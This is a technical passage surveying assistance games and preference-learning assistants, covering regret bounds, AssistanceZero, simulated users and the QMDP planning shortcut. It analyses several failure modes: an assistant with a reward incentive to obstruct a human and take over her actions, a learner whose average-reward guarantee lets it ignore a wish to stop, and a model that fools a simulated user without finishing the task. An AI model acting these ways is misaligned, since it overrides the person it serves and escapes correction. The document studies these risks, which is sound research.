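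Speech gives people far more signals than any control panel, but it does not solve the coverage problem, because the assistant's algorithm treats every signal as an arbitrary symbol and learns its meaning separately. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words there are 10³⁰ possible ten-word sentences, so the assistant would almost never hear the same one twice. To benefit from language, it would need to know in advance how the meanings of similar sentences are related, and this model does not represent those relationships.

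### Preferences that react to play

All these guarantees assume that the sequence of preferences is fixed before the first round. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the guarantees fail if each new preference may depend on the policies the players have used so far.

Consider a game with N preferences and N − 1 signals, in which the assistant earns 1 for naming the human's preference. For the pair to succeed more than half the time on a given preference, there must be a signal that the assistant interprets as that preference more than half the time. Each signal can do this for only one preference. At least one preference is therefore understood no more than half the time, and an opponent who knows the players' policies can choose it every round. The best fixed pair in hindsight gives up only on the rarest preference, so it succeeds in at least (N − 1)/N of the rounds. The players' regret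 is at least

(N − 2)/(2N) · T,

which grows in proportion to T. With ten preferences, the benchmark succeeds at least 90% of the time. Even 63% of that is about 57%, and the players get at most 50%.

People's wishes change in response to what an assistant does, for example when someone tires of soup after being served it all week, though people do not usually choose their wishes to confuse the assistant. The theorem shows that proving that learning succeeds in such cases would require some assumption about how preferences change. It does not show that learning fails.

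### What an average leaves out

An assistant can have low average regret and still serve some preferences badly. In the two-button game, a robot that always runs C, whichever button the human presses, earns 4/6, or 67%, of the optimum. It has no regret measured against 63% of the optimum, although it has learned nothing about her signals and never satisfies preferences 1 and 6.

The bound allows one of these preferences to be a wish for the robot to stop. This is an inference from the bound, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues do not discuss it. Suppose preference 1 is that wish, and only routine A, which ends with the robot switching everything off, satisfies it. If the wish is even slightly rarer than preference 6, the greedy planner chooses C and then B. The human then has no button that stops the robot, but the average reward is still about 83% of the optimum.

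More generally, the bound allows the players to ignore any preference that contributes less than 1/e (about 37%) of the best pair's reward, provided they do well enough on the others. A wish to stop that comes up once in a thousand rounds would have to matter almost 600 times as much as an ordinary preference before the bound protected it. A guarantee measured against the full optimum would be stronger but still not enough. If three preferences each need their own routine and there are only two buttons, the best pair drops the one that contributes least.

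A designer who knows which wish the user must always be able to communicate can reserve a signal for it. In the example, if the designer assigns A to one button and then chooses greedily, B goes on the other, and all six preferences are satisfied. In other games, reserving a signal would reduce the average reward.

When nobody knows which preference is critical, the planner could try to maximise the reward for the preference it serves worst. Chen, Lucier and colleagues show how to do this by choosing randomly among several solutions. Applied to the buttons, their method would run the greedy planner many times, each time giving more weight to preferences that earlier runs served badly, and pick one of the resulting policies at random. Every preference would then get, on average, close to 63% of the best worst-case reward. In the example, this guarantees only that the robot obeys a wish to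 stop in about 63% of cases, which is too unreliable for an off switch. The human would also need to know which policy the robot had drawn.

Finding a single fixed policy with the same guarantee is NP-hard. Anari and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the planner combine several solutions, each of which satisfies the original limits. In the button example, this means giving the human more buttons. Each further greedy pass at least halves the remaining shortfall. For six preferences and a 10% tolerance, their formula gives seven times as many buttons, but the example needs only one more because A, B and C together satisfy everyone.

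Averages are especially misleading when a mistake is irreversible. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that a learner can make arbitrarily many serious mistakes while its average regret goes to zero. For example, regret of T^(3/4) over 100 million rounds allows a million rounds with no reward. They instead treat each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round and aim to maximise the product of the payoffs, so a single zero makes the whole product zero. Their learner can ask a mentor what to do, and it assumes that what is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones.

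In general, a learner provably must either keep asking a mentor for help at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn under standard conditions, both the rate of asking and the total extra risk compared with the mentor go to zero as the number of rounds grows. A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), has the learner act on its own in familiar states and ask in unfamiliar ones. The assistant in the repeated game cannot ask, so if the same button signals both a wish to stop and routine C, it runs routine C.

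## AssistanceZero: learned planning with an enormous number of goals

The solvers described so far all store lists of things such as goals, plans or replies to signals. No computer could store such a list for the building game by Laidlaw and colleagues, where the goal might be any of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. Their assistant, AssistanceZero, replaces the exact calculations in the assistance POMDP with predictions from a neural network.

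### A house that only the human can see

The game is a simplified version of Minecraft, in which players build with cube-shaped blocks. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. At each step a player can wait, move, break a block or place one. Because placing a block means choosing both a location and a type, there are over 20,000 possible actions, though the rules allow only a small share of them at any moment. An episode lasts up to 1,500 steps.

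Only the human can see the goal house. The houses come from a collection that people built for an earlier research project, and the researchers set some aside for testing. The shared reward is the reduction in edit distance, which is the number of place and break actions still needed to turn the current structure into the goal. A correct action usually earns +1 and an incorrect one −1. Before discounting, the rewards add up to the total progress, so the assistant gains nothing by tearing a wall down and rebuilding it.

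The human and the assistant see each other's actions but cannot talk. Some kinds of help require little knowledge of the goal. For example, the assistant can dig out the foundation once the human has outlined it. Adding the final decorations requires much more specific information.

### Why PPO learned to do nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular reinforcement learning algorithm that plays many episodes and makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. PPO easily learned to build houses it could see, but it barely helped when the house was hidden. The table shows averages over 1,000 episodes with unseen houses and a simulated human who imitates real players.

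| Assistant | House completed | Human's place and break actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| The same, rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| The same, with extra training on placing the right blocks | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
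| AssistanceZero, no search when tested | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

If an action is correct with probability p and does damage otherwise, its expected reward is 2p − 1, which is negative when p is below one half. An untrained assistant acts almost at random, so the clearest training signal early on is that placing and breaking blocks loses points. PPO therefore learns to avoid both actions, so it gathers little experience of when they would help.

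The reward is also noisy, because it includes the results of the human's actions and because even a sensible guess about the house is sometimes wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues believe PPO fails because it has to learn both what the human wants and how to act on it from this one signal. However, giving PPO a separate goal-prediction task did not solve the problem, and the best of the 21 variants did not use one. Across the variants, the assistant's share ranged from −14.4% to 7.2%, where a negative share means it did more damage than building.

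### The danger in rewarding only the assistant's own actions

The third and fourth assistants in the table were rewarded only for their own blocks, which made the reward signal less noisy. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might have an incentive to stop the human from acting so that it can take those actions itself.

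Suppose 20 blocks remain and both players know where they go. If they work side by side, each places ten. With the paper's discount factor of 0.95, the shared reward is 16.1 and the assistant's own part is 8.0. If the assistant could instead shut the human out with two misplaced blocks, place all 20 itself, and then remove the obstruction, its own reward would rise to 10.3 and the shared reward would fall to the same amount. The assistant would also gain from the human's mistakes, since it would earn a point for repairing each one and lose nothing when she made it.

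The paper does not report testing whether any PPO assistant behaved this way. The incentive comes from the altered reward, so a more exact solver would exploit it more fully. AssistanceZero avoids this incentive by keeping the shared reward.

### One network with four outputs

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by combining a neural network with tree search. AlphaZero can search because it knows the rules and can work out what position follows each move. In the assistance POMDP, the next state depends on what the human does and the reward depends on a house the assistant cannot see. AssistanceZero therefore learns to predict both. Its network is recurrent, meaning that it carries a memory of the history so far, and it has four outputs, or heads:

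| Head | What it predicts | What training compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which action the assistant should take | The actions that the tree search favoured |
| Value | The total discounted reward still to come | The reward the players went on to earn |
| Goal | The block type at each location of the finished house | The true house |
| Human action | What the human will do next | What the simulated human did |

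During training, the assistant repeatedly plays episodes using the search, and the network learns from the results. A fifth term in the training objective keeps the goal predictions close to earlier ones, because the goal head tended to overfit to the most recent houses. In a smaller test, removing this term lowered the assistant's share from 25% to 18%, each give or take about five points. Removing the memory lowered the share to roughly zero.

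### How the belief changes inside the search

A search can account for the value of information only if it updates the belief along its branches. If it kept its current belief throughout, it would score an informative future no higher than an uninformative one. The paper's appendix shows that AssistanceZero updates the belief inside the tree.

Each node of the tree is a whole history h of states and actions, not just an arrangement of blocks. At a node, the search picks the assistant's action a with the highest value of

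Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)).

Q(h, a) is the average return the search has found for the action so far, and π(a | h) is the policy head's probability for it. N(h, a) counts how often the search has tried the action, N(h) is the total for all actions, and c sets how much the search explores. The search then draws a human action from the human-action head and adds both actions and the new state to the history, producing h′. When it reaches a new history, it runs the network again and gets a new prediction of the goal. It estimates the reward for the step as

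Σ_θ p(θ | h′) R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ),

and passes the rewards and the predicted future value back up the tree.

Suppose the assistant assigns a 55% probability to the human wanting a second floor, and her next action will show whether she does. A block for that floor earns +1 if she wants it and −1 if she doesn't, and nobody can remove it once it is placed. Placing it now is worth 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. Waiting one step and placing it only if she wants the floor is worth 0.95 × 0.55, or about 0.52. A search that updates the belief would therefore wait, while one that keeps the belief at 55% would value waiting at only 0.95 × 0.10 and place the block immediately.

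In the actual game, the assistant can break a misplaced block on the next step and regain the lost point. Placing the block now is then worth 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.45, or about 0.53, slightly more than waiting, if the assistant has no better use for the repair step. So although the search can value information, the assistant rarely gains much by waiting in this game. Mistakes can matter more in other building tasks. *MindZero* (2026) tests a helper that must infer which two coloured blocks a human wants to put together, and helping too early with the wrong pair can incur a large penalty.

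Inside its search tree, AssistanceZero predicts updated beliefs instead of computing them with Bayes' rule. Under Bayes' rule, the beliefs that might follow the human's next action must average out to the current belief. AssistanceZero's training doesn't enforce this, so its search could overestimate or underestimate how much the assistant will learn.

The appendix also describes a refinement for games like this one, where the reward splits into a part for each player. The search scores the human's action using the goal prediction made after she acts, because her action is evidence about the goal. If a location had only a 30% chance of needing a brick before she put one there, using the earlier prediction would count her brick as a probable mistake. The assistant chooses its own action without seeing hers, so the search can score that action using the earlier prediction, which gives the same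 result on average as the later one but with less random variation.

### What the network and search leave out

The goal head gives ten probabilities for each of 1,100 locations, or 11,000 numbers, instead of a probability for every possible house. Suppose the walls are equally likely to be all brick or all wood. The goal head gives each wall location a 50% chance of brick, just as it would if the two materials were mixed at random. This doesn't affect the expected reward of the next block, because the edit distance counts each location separately. The link between locations matters once the human places the first brick, but the network can still capture it, because it receives the updated history and can then predict brick for all the walls. The simplification would lose more in a game whose reward depended on combinations, such as a door that is useful only if a path leads to it.

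The search is small, with 100 simulations per decision during training and 20 during evaluation. Each simulation adds one node to the tree, and the assistant relies on the value head to estimate rewards beyond those nodes. The discount factor also limits how far ahead the assistant looks, since a reward 60 steps away counts for less than 5% of its undiscounted value.

Removing the search at test time did not lower performance, as the table shows. By then the policy head had learned to imitate the search's choices. Without search, the assistant can take future information into account only as far as the policy head learned to in training. The researchers did not report a version trained without search, so their results do not separate the effect of search from that of the other changes. The training settings also imply about 8.2 million steps of play for AssistanceZero and 4.9 million for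 PPO, though more training might not have helped an assistant that had stopped building.

No theorem bounds how close the result comes to the true best response. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) credits AssistanceZero with good empirical performance but lists provably optimal play as an open problem.

### Eight models of the human

AssistanceZero needs a simulated human to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models, using 18 recorded episodes in which five people built houses. In half of the episodes, an experienced player acted as the assistant. Two models learned only to maximise reward, one through PPO and the other through AlphaZero. Three learned only to imitate people, one from the recordings of people building alone, one from those of people building with help, and one from both. The other three used piKL, which starts from one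 of the imitation models and uses tree search to find actions that are both rewarding and typical of people.

The table compares the models trained on both kinds of recording with the two reward maximisers. Prediction error is cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to what people did.

| Model of a human building alone | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
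|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The reward maximisers built much faster than people and predicted people's actions badly. The imitation model predicted people best but built too slowly, probably because small errors led it into situations unlike those in the recordings. The piKL model came close to people on both measures, although the researchers had tuned how strongly it pursued reward to balance the two.

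They then trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with piKL generally did best, and those trained with the two reward maximisers did worst. Models that matched people better therefore produced assistants that worked with a wider range of simulated humans, though all the human data came from just five players.

### Tests against imitation and with real people

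With the piKL human, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 245 to 179. Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with two assistants trained much as language models usually are. The first learned from 10,000 simulated episodes to predict human actions without seeing the goals. The second also underwent supervised fine-tuning to imitate the expert assistant. They built only 2.3% and 2.9% of the house, respectively.

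The researchers tried 540 combinations of settings for the fine-tuned assistant, but it had only nine episodes of expert help to imitate. The comparison shows that planning against a simulated human can make good use of scarce data, but it is weaker evidence of how fine-tuning would do with thousands of demonstrations. The researchers did not test reinforcement learning from human feedback, partly because people would find it hard to rate a single step to the left or right.

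They also had 16 people each build one house five times. After a practice round, each person built it once alone, once with the fine-tuned assistant, once with AssistanceZero and once with an expert human assistant, in an order that varied between participants. Participants rated the helpfulness of the fine-tuned assistant at 1.7 on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the expert at 4.0, with 90% confidence intervals of 0.3 to 0.5 points either way. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

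Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In one example, the assistant built the walls too high. When the human broke one of the extra blocks, it inferred the right height and removed the rest, though nobody had programmed it to do so. The evidence for this behaviour comes from examples and participants' comments, and the paper does not measure how often the assistant ignored or misread a correction.

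The game had no off switch. Participants could undo the assistant's work but could not order it to stop. The assistant could not ask questions and learned from the participants' ordinary actions. The study therefore provides no evidence about whether AssistanceZero would accept being switched off or give something up to get an answer.

### Training language models with simulated users

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed applying the same approach to language models. The actions would be chat messages, and θ would be a description of the user's task. One model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. Since the judge would have the task description, an assistant that fooled the user without completing the task would still score badly.

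Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, ran an experiment with the same elements. They trained small language models as assistants in conversations of up to five exchanges with a simulated user. The user and the judges knew what the user wanted, but the assistant did not. One simulated user was a general model prompted to act as a user. Another was the same model after further training on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

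In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing user won only 51% of comparisons with the original, untrained assistant, while the one trained with the more realistic user won 58%. As in the building game, a simulated human based on human data produced the better assistant. On an automated benchmark, using a larger model to simulate the realistic user improved the assistant further, but using a larger model for the role-playing user did not. The assistants learned directly from the judges' scores, without searching or keeping an explicit belief about the goal. The study measured which replies people preferred, not whether an assistant asked questions when it should have.

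*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) found that a reward signal taken from the simulated user trained a better assistant than an external judge did, with much less computing. However, this method removes the external judge, which was meant to catch an assistant that fools the user.

People often start a conversation without knowing exactly what they want, whereas an assistance game assumes that the human knows θ from the beginning. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) trains assistants with simulated users who work out their goals along the way, and reports that satisfaction and efficiency improved, including with real users. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) avoids inferring goals. Its coding assistant writes only the text that is easy to predict and leaves the important decisions to the programmer.

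### Beliefs and questions in plain language

Other successors keep an explicit belief, written in ordinary language. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extends assistance games to sets of goals that can grow or change. A user might start by asking for cake ingredients and later add that the cake must be dairy-free. The paper's system, GOOD, uses a language model to propose goals, discard unlikely ones and rank the rest, then gives the likely goals to another model that chooses an action.

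In tests on shopping, household robotics and coding, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat systems that relied only on the conversation or a summary of it. Language models did most of the scoring and played the users. A separate test with 30 multiple-choice questions suggests that the difficulty is in generating the right candidate answer. When the candidates included the right answer, GOOD's method of comparing them in pairs always found it, while asking a model directly succeeded about 56% to 63% of the time. When a model had to generate the candidates first, the pairwise method found the right answer only a third of the time, about the same as the alternatives. Ma and colleagues do not claim that GOOD is optimal.

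Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, address costly questions. They argue that existing solvers, including AssistanceZero, cannot be applied to goals and conversations in natural language. Their system, REVOIR, assigns weights to a few possible interpretations of the user's request. To decide whether a question is worth asking, it simulates the answers the user might give. For each answer, it updates the weights and estimates how good its next action would be.

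Suppose a request has two possible meanings, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. A correct answer is worth 1, and asking a question subtracts 0.1. If the assistant's first answer ends the conversation, asking is worth 0.9 and guessing is worth 0.6. If the user can correct a wrong answer, and a correction also subtracts 0.1, guessing is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, so the assistant should guess. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous questions with and without such corrections. With the model used for this comparison, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total when users could correct it. Reasoning models given no explicit calculation of this kind generally asked fewer questions when allowed to think longer.

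In a simulated household with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples from other users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. The penalty for each question was only 0.0005, so the test hardly covered cases where interruptions are heavily penalized. REVOIR also had to ask all its questions before it started the task.

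Language models simulated the users in all these tests, though REVOIR's model of the user differed from the simulated user it was tested with. REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question whose answer is useful only in combination with a later one.

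## How planning shortcuts change when the assistant asks

An assistant that plans exactly asks a question only when the answer is worth the penalty for asking, but one that simplifies the future to save computing time may misjudge this. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a 2020 paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues, describes how an optimal assistant would use questions. Common shortcuts preserve only some of this behaviour.

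### Crust first, filling later

Shah explained the paper's examples in a 2022 interview on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning. In one, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. The robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot makes the crust, waits for Alice to come home, asks which filling she wants and adds it. The plan depends on an answer the robot doesn't have when it starts.

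The paper contrasts this with reward learning, in which one module infers what the human wants and a second module then acts on the result. The second module may receive a probability distribution over rewards, but it can't ask the human anything. According to Shah, an assistance game becomes equivalent to reward learning if all communication has to happen before the robot starts acting. Alice's robot would then have to choose a filling before it touched the flour, while she was still at the office.

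A household robot that tried to learn Alice's entire reward function might ask when she likes to have dinner and what colour she would paint her house, since both answers would tell it something about θ. An optimal assistant asks only about dinner, because it doesn't expect to need the other answer and can ask later if that changes.

A question can yield a lot of information and still not be worth asking. If Alice is equally likely to prefer any of eight paint colours, asking which one she prefers yields three bits of information. Asking whether she wants soup (probability 0.6) or salad (0.4) yields only 0.97 bits, so an assistant that maximised information would ask about the paint first. But if there is a one in 1,000 chance that it will ever paint the house, and getting the colour right is worth 1, the answer is worth at most 0.001. A penalty above 0.001 for interrupting her therefore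 rules the question out.

The robot can also learn without asking. It might start by putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher, which is useful whatever Alice has planned. When it sees her collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl and the egg beater. The assistant thus helps with the pie she is making now, whereas a reward learner could watch her bake one pie and help with the next.

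Shah said that the paper is about whether optimal behaviour is what people would want, and that it leaves aside how to compute that behaviour. A practical assistant has to approximate the optimum, and its approximation may assign no value to the answer it would get by asking a person a question.

### Four shortcuts in one game

One shortcut is to act as if the most likely goal were certain. Another is to draw a goal at random, according to the planner's belief, and treat that one as certain. A myopic policy picks the action with the highest expected immediate reward. The fourth shortcut, QMDP, comes from *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995), and Fern and colleagues used it in their door and recipe games. It scores each action by its value to an assistant that knew the goal, averaged over the belief. It is also called hindsight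 optimisation, because it values the future as if the assistant would know the goal when choosing its later actions.

Suppose a robot has to make either soup or salad, and believes there is a 0.6 probability that the human wants soup. The right meal earns +1 and the wrong one −1, and making either meal ends the game. The robot can also ask her which she wants, at a penalty of 0.1, and she will answer truthfully. Or it can wait, which has no penalty but reveals nothing. Asking and waiting each take one step, and the discount factor is 0.95.

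| Planner | What it does | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | Asks, then makes the right meal | 0.85 |
| Most likely goal | Makes soup | 0.20 |
| Myopic policy | Makes soup | 0.20 |
| One sampled goal | Makes soup 60% of the time, salad 40% | 0.04 |
| QMDP | Waits forever | 0 |

Asking is worth −0.1 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.85, and making soup immediately is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Sampling averages only 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04 because it sometimes picks the less likely meal, which is worth −0.2.

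None of the four asks. A planner that treats one goal as certain has nothing to ask about. The myopic policy counts the immediate penalty for a question but not the benefit on the next step. QMDP looks ahead, but it treats the goal as known on the next step whatever the assistant does now.

The myopic policy and the most-likely-goal shortcut choose the same action here only because guessing has a positive expected reward. If the wrong meal earned −2, making soup would have an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. The myopic policy would then wait forever and earn 0, while the most-likely-goal shortcut would still make soup. Asking would still be worth 0.85.

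Guessing would do less harm if the wrong meal didn't end the game and the robot could make the right one on the next step. Making soup first would then be worth 0.6 + 0.4 × (−1 + 0.95) = 0.58, and sampling would be worth about 0.50. The entropy bound for Fern and Tadepalli's greedy rule likewise relies on rejected offers being harmless.

### Why QMDP keeps waiting

The QMDP calculation for the soup-or-salad game looks like this:

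| Action | Value if she wants soup | Value if she wants salad | QMDP average | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make soup | 1 | −1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Make salad | −1 | 1 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Ask | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Wait | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

The correct value in the last column is what the action would be worth if the robot played optimally afterwards. Only QMDP's figure for waiting is wrong. After a truthful answer, the robot knows the goal, as QMDP assumes. After waiting, it knows no more than before, and the best it can do is ask one step late, which is worth 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.81. QMDP instead gives waiting the value of making the right meal on the next step. On that step, the robot has the same belief, repeats the calculation and waits again.

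QMDP never underestimates the value of an action, because an assistant that knew the goal could always do at least as well as one that didn't. In this game, its overestimates make the robot too cautious. Under the exact solution, the robot asks until it is 92.5% sure which meal is wanted and then makes it, while under QMDP it waits until it is 97.5% sure. A robot that is 95% sure could expect to earn 0.9 by making the meal, but under QMDP it waits and earns nothing.

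If waiting carries a penalty of 0.2, QMDP values it at only 0.75, so the robot asks. QMDP still attaches no value to the answer. The robot asks because asking now has the smallest penalty of the actions that don't commit it to a meal. Suppose the robot can also play a chime, which has a penalty of 0.05 and reveals nothing. QMDP values the chime at 0.90, so the robot plays it at every step and never asks, and the discounted penalties add up to 1. An assistant that asks questions in tests may therefore be doing so for a reason that no longer applies when an action with a smaller penalty is available.

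In the pie example, QMDP would get the first half of the plan right because making the crust is useful for all three fillings and so has a high average value. Once the crust was ready, QMDP would put off choosing a filling, as the optimal plan does. But when Alice came home, it might keep waiting for the answer instead of asking her.

Fern and colleagues also report that QMDP often does nothing when the goal is very unclear, which is at least harmless. Their door game could not expose this problem, because opening the wrong door was no worse for the user than opening none, so the assistant never chose to do nothing.

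### Helping with several goals at once

QMDP has worked well with human users in a setting where the assistant did not need to ask. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) applied it to shared autonomy, in which a person and a program control the same robot. The person steers a robot arm towards an object with joysticks, and the program adds its own movements. The program doesn't know which object the person wants, so it infers this from how well each joystick movement would serve each possible goal.

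The usual approach was to predict one goal and help only when that goal was likely enough, a more careful version of acting on the most likely goal. QMDP can help earlier. If two objects are both ahead of a robot arm, moving forward has a high average value even when both are equally likely to be the goal. If the arm is exactly between two equally likely objects, no movement helps with both, so the program does nothing until the person steers.

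Some prediction methods compare only the arm's starting and current positions. With those, a program that moved the arm towards the cup would count its own movement as evidence that the person wanted the cup, and would grow more and more confident. Javdani and colleagues avoided this by updating the program's belief only from the joystick inputs. To simplify planning, they calculated each goal's value as though the person would stop steering and the robot would finish alone, even though the program relied on further input to correct its belief.

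Ten people with experience in robotics used the arm to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, once each with QMDP and once each with the older approach. Half used QMDP first. Participants were significantly faster with QMDP (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021). But they tended to prefer the older approach, with an average rating of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (older approach) to 7 (QMDP), though with so few people this preference was not statistically significant. They did feel more in control with the older approach, and one disliked the feeling that QMDP had "a mind of its own". Some of those who preferred the older approach had often steered against the program's movements.

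*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) reports a larger study with a harder task. Using a joystick, 23 able-bodied people tried to position a robot arm's fork above one of three bites of food. The joystick could control only two of the arm's six directions of movement at a time, so they had to switch between modes repeatedly. Each person made five attempts with each of four methods: no assistance, the older approach, QMDP, and a fully autonomous robot that chose a bite itself. The researchers excluded one person who had not understood the instructions.

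The older approach helped for only 31% of the time on average, and took about 29 seconds to reach the confidence level it needed to start. People picked up the bite they wanted more often with QMDP than without assistance (p = 0.021) or with the older approach, though the second difference was only just significant (p = 0.0498). They were also faster with QMDP than with the older approach, used the joystick less and, unlike in the first study, preferred QMDP. They said the most useful help came early, when the program turned the fork and brought it close to all the bites.

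The same paper also tested QMDP on a robot that stamped boxes while a person wrapped others. With QMDP, people spent less time idle and less time colliding with the robot than when the robot first predicted which box they would choose. Results for total time were mixed, because a robot that has settled on one box can use a faster motion planner.

These studies show that averaging over goals can be better than waiting for a confident prediction, but they don't show how QMDP compares with an assistant that asks. In the feeding study, participants said aloud which bite they wanted before they started steering, so that the researchers could tell whether they succeeded. The program then had to infer from the joystick what it could have learned by asking one question. Javdani and colleagues give two reasons for not relying on questions. Many goals, such as exactly where to set down an object or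 how large a bite to cut, are hard to put into words, and earlier studies found that making people state their goals led to worse collaboration.

### When people reveal their goals unprompted

Javdani and colleagues acknowledge that QMDP performs poorly when an assistant has to gather information deliberately, but they argue that a person with a joystick gives information all the time. If the best movement is the same for several goals, the program can make it without knowing which goal is right. If the best movements differ, the person's steering soon shows the intended goal. They cite robotics research by Koval and colleagues in which QMDP did about as well as planners that accounted for the value of information, in a setting where information was similarly easy to get.

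They also point out that deliberately gathering information could annoy the person. To learn the most from the joystick, the program would have to move the arm to a place where the person would steer very differently for each goal, even if that took the arm off the person's intended path. QMDP never moves the arm off course to gather information.

The soup-or-salad game shows how much information the defence requires. Suppose that whenever the robot waits, there is a probability q that the human does something that settles which meal she wants. Waiting until this happens and then making the meal is worth

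0.95q / (0.05 + 0.95q).

If q is 0.5, the value of waiting is about 0.90, which is better than asking. If q is 0.1, it is about 0.66, which is worse than asking but more than three times as good as guessing. Waiting is better than asking when q is above about 0.30, and better than guessing when q is above about 0.013. QMDP can therefore do well even though it assumes q is always 1, as long as the human reveals her goal fairly quickly.

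The human's action doesn't reveal her goal if she would act the same way for either one. In the kitchen where she always starts with the onion, q is therefore 0 at that step. It is also 0 if she is waiting for the robot to act. The robot then waits for her to reveal her goal while she waits for it to help, although either could end the wait by speaking.

The assistant must also get the information before it makes a choice it can't undo. A robot arm that has drifted towards the wrong object can move back, but if a robot has already put cherries in the pie, it is too late to learn from Alice reaching for the apples.

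People may also change their behaviour when an assistant helps them. Javdani and colleagues assumed that users steer as though they were alone, but some participants let the program do most of the steering and only corrected it. These corrections can be informative. If someone stops steering altogether, however, the program's belief about their goal doesn't change, and the arm moves to the position that best compromises between the possible goals.

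QMDP's assumption holds exactly in the games that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identified, where a single signal from the human reveals the goal. The signal does this only if the human chooses different actions for different goals, and a user who steers as if no assistant were there may do so only by accident.

### Looking far enough ahead to ask

When information matters, Fern and colleagues recommend combining a shortcut with a shallow search. For each action, the search samples b possible responses from the user, updates the belief after each one, and repeats this for d steps. It then uses the shortcut to estimate the value of everything that follows. As b and d grow, the result approaches the optimum, but the computing time grows exponentially with d.

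The search depth needed for the robot to ask depends on the shortcut used at the end of the search. With QMDP in the soup-or-salad game, one step is not enough. Waiting leaves the belief unchanged, and QMDP assigns that belief a value of 0.95, so the value of waiting is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90, still more than the 0.85 for asking. With two steps, the value of waiting falls to 0.857. With three, it falls to 0.81, and the robot asks.

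If the discount factor is 0.99 instead of 0.95, the search needs 11 steps. With four actions and two sampled responses to each, it would have to evaluate more than eight billion beliefs. With no discounting and no deadline, the robot never asks, no matter how many steps the search covers, because it can always postpone by one more step the moment when it assumes it will become certain.

A more pessimistic estimate, calculated as if the robot had to choose a meal as soon as the look-ahead ends, solves this problem. After waiting one step, the robot would have to guess, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. After asking, it would know the meal, so asking is still worth 0.85, and one step of search is enough to show that asking is better.

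The rollouts that Fern and colleagues used are similarly pessimistic, because they assume that the user finishes alone after one action by the assistant. Waiting is then no longer valued as if perfect help would follow, which may explain why the version with rollouts did better in the recipe game. But without search, rollouts give no value to asking a question, because they assume the assistant will never act on the answer.

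The number of samples also affects how often the robot asks. In the published algorithm, the search estimates even the immediate reward from sampled goals. If it draws only one goal for each action, making soup appears to be worth +1, more than asking, whenever the sampled goal is soup. Using one step of search, the pessimistic estimate and separate samples for each action, the robot would ask only 24% of the time with one sample per action, 54% with two, and more than 99% with ten. The search could avoid these errors by averaging the immediate reward over the whole belief, which takes very little computing when there are few goals.

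REVOIR, the 2026 system by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, makes a one-step calculation of this kind for questions in ordinary language. The calculation is practical even with many options. With 20 questions, five possible answers to each and 50 actions, it takes 5,000 evaluations.

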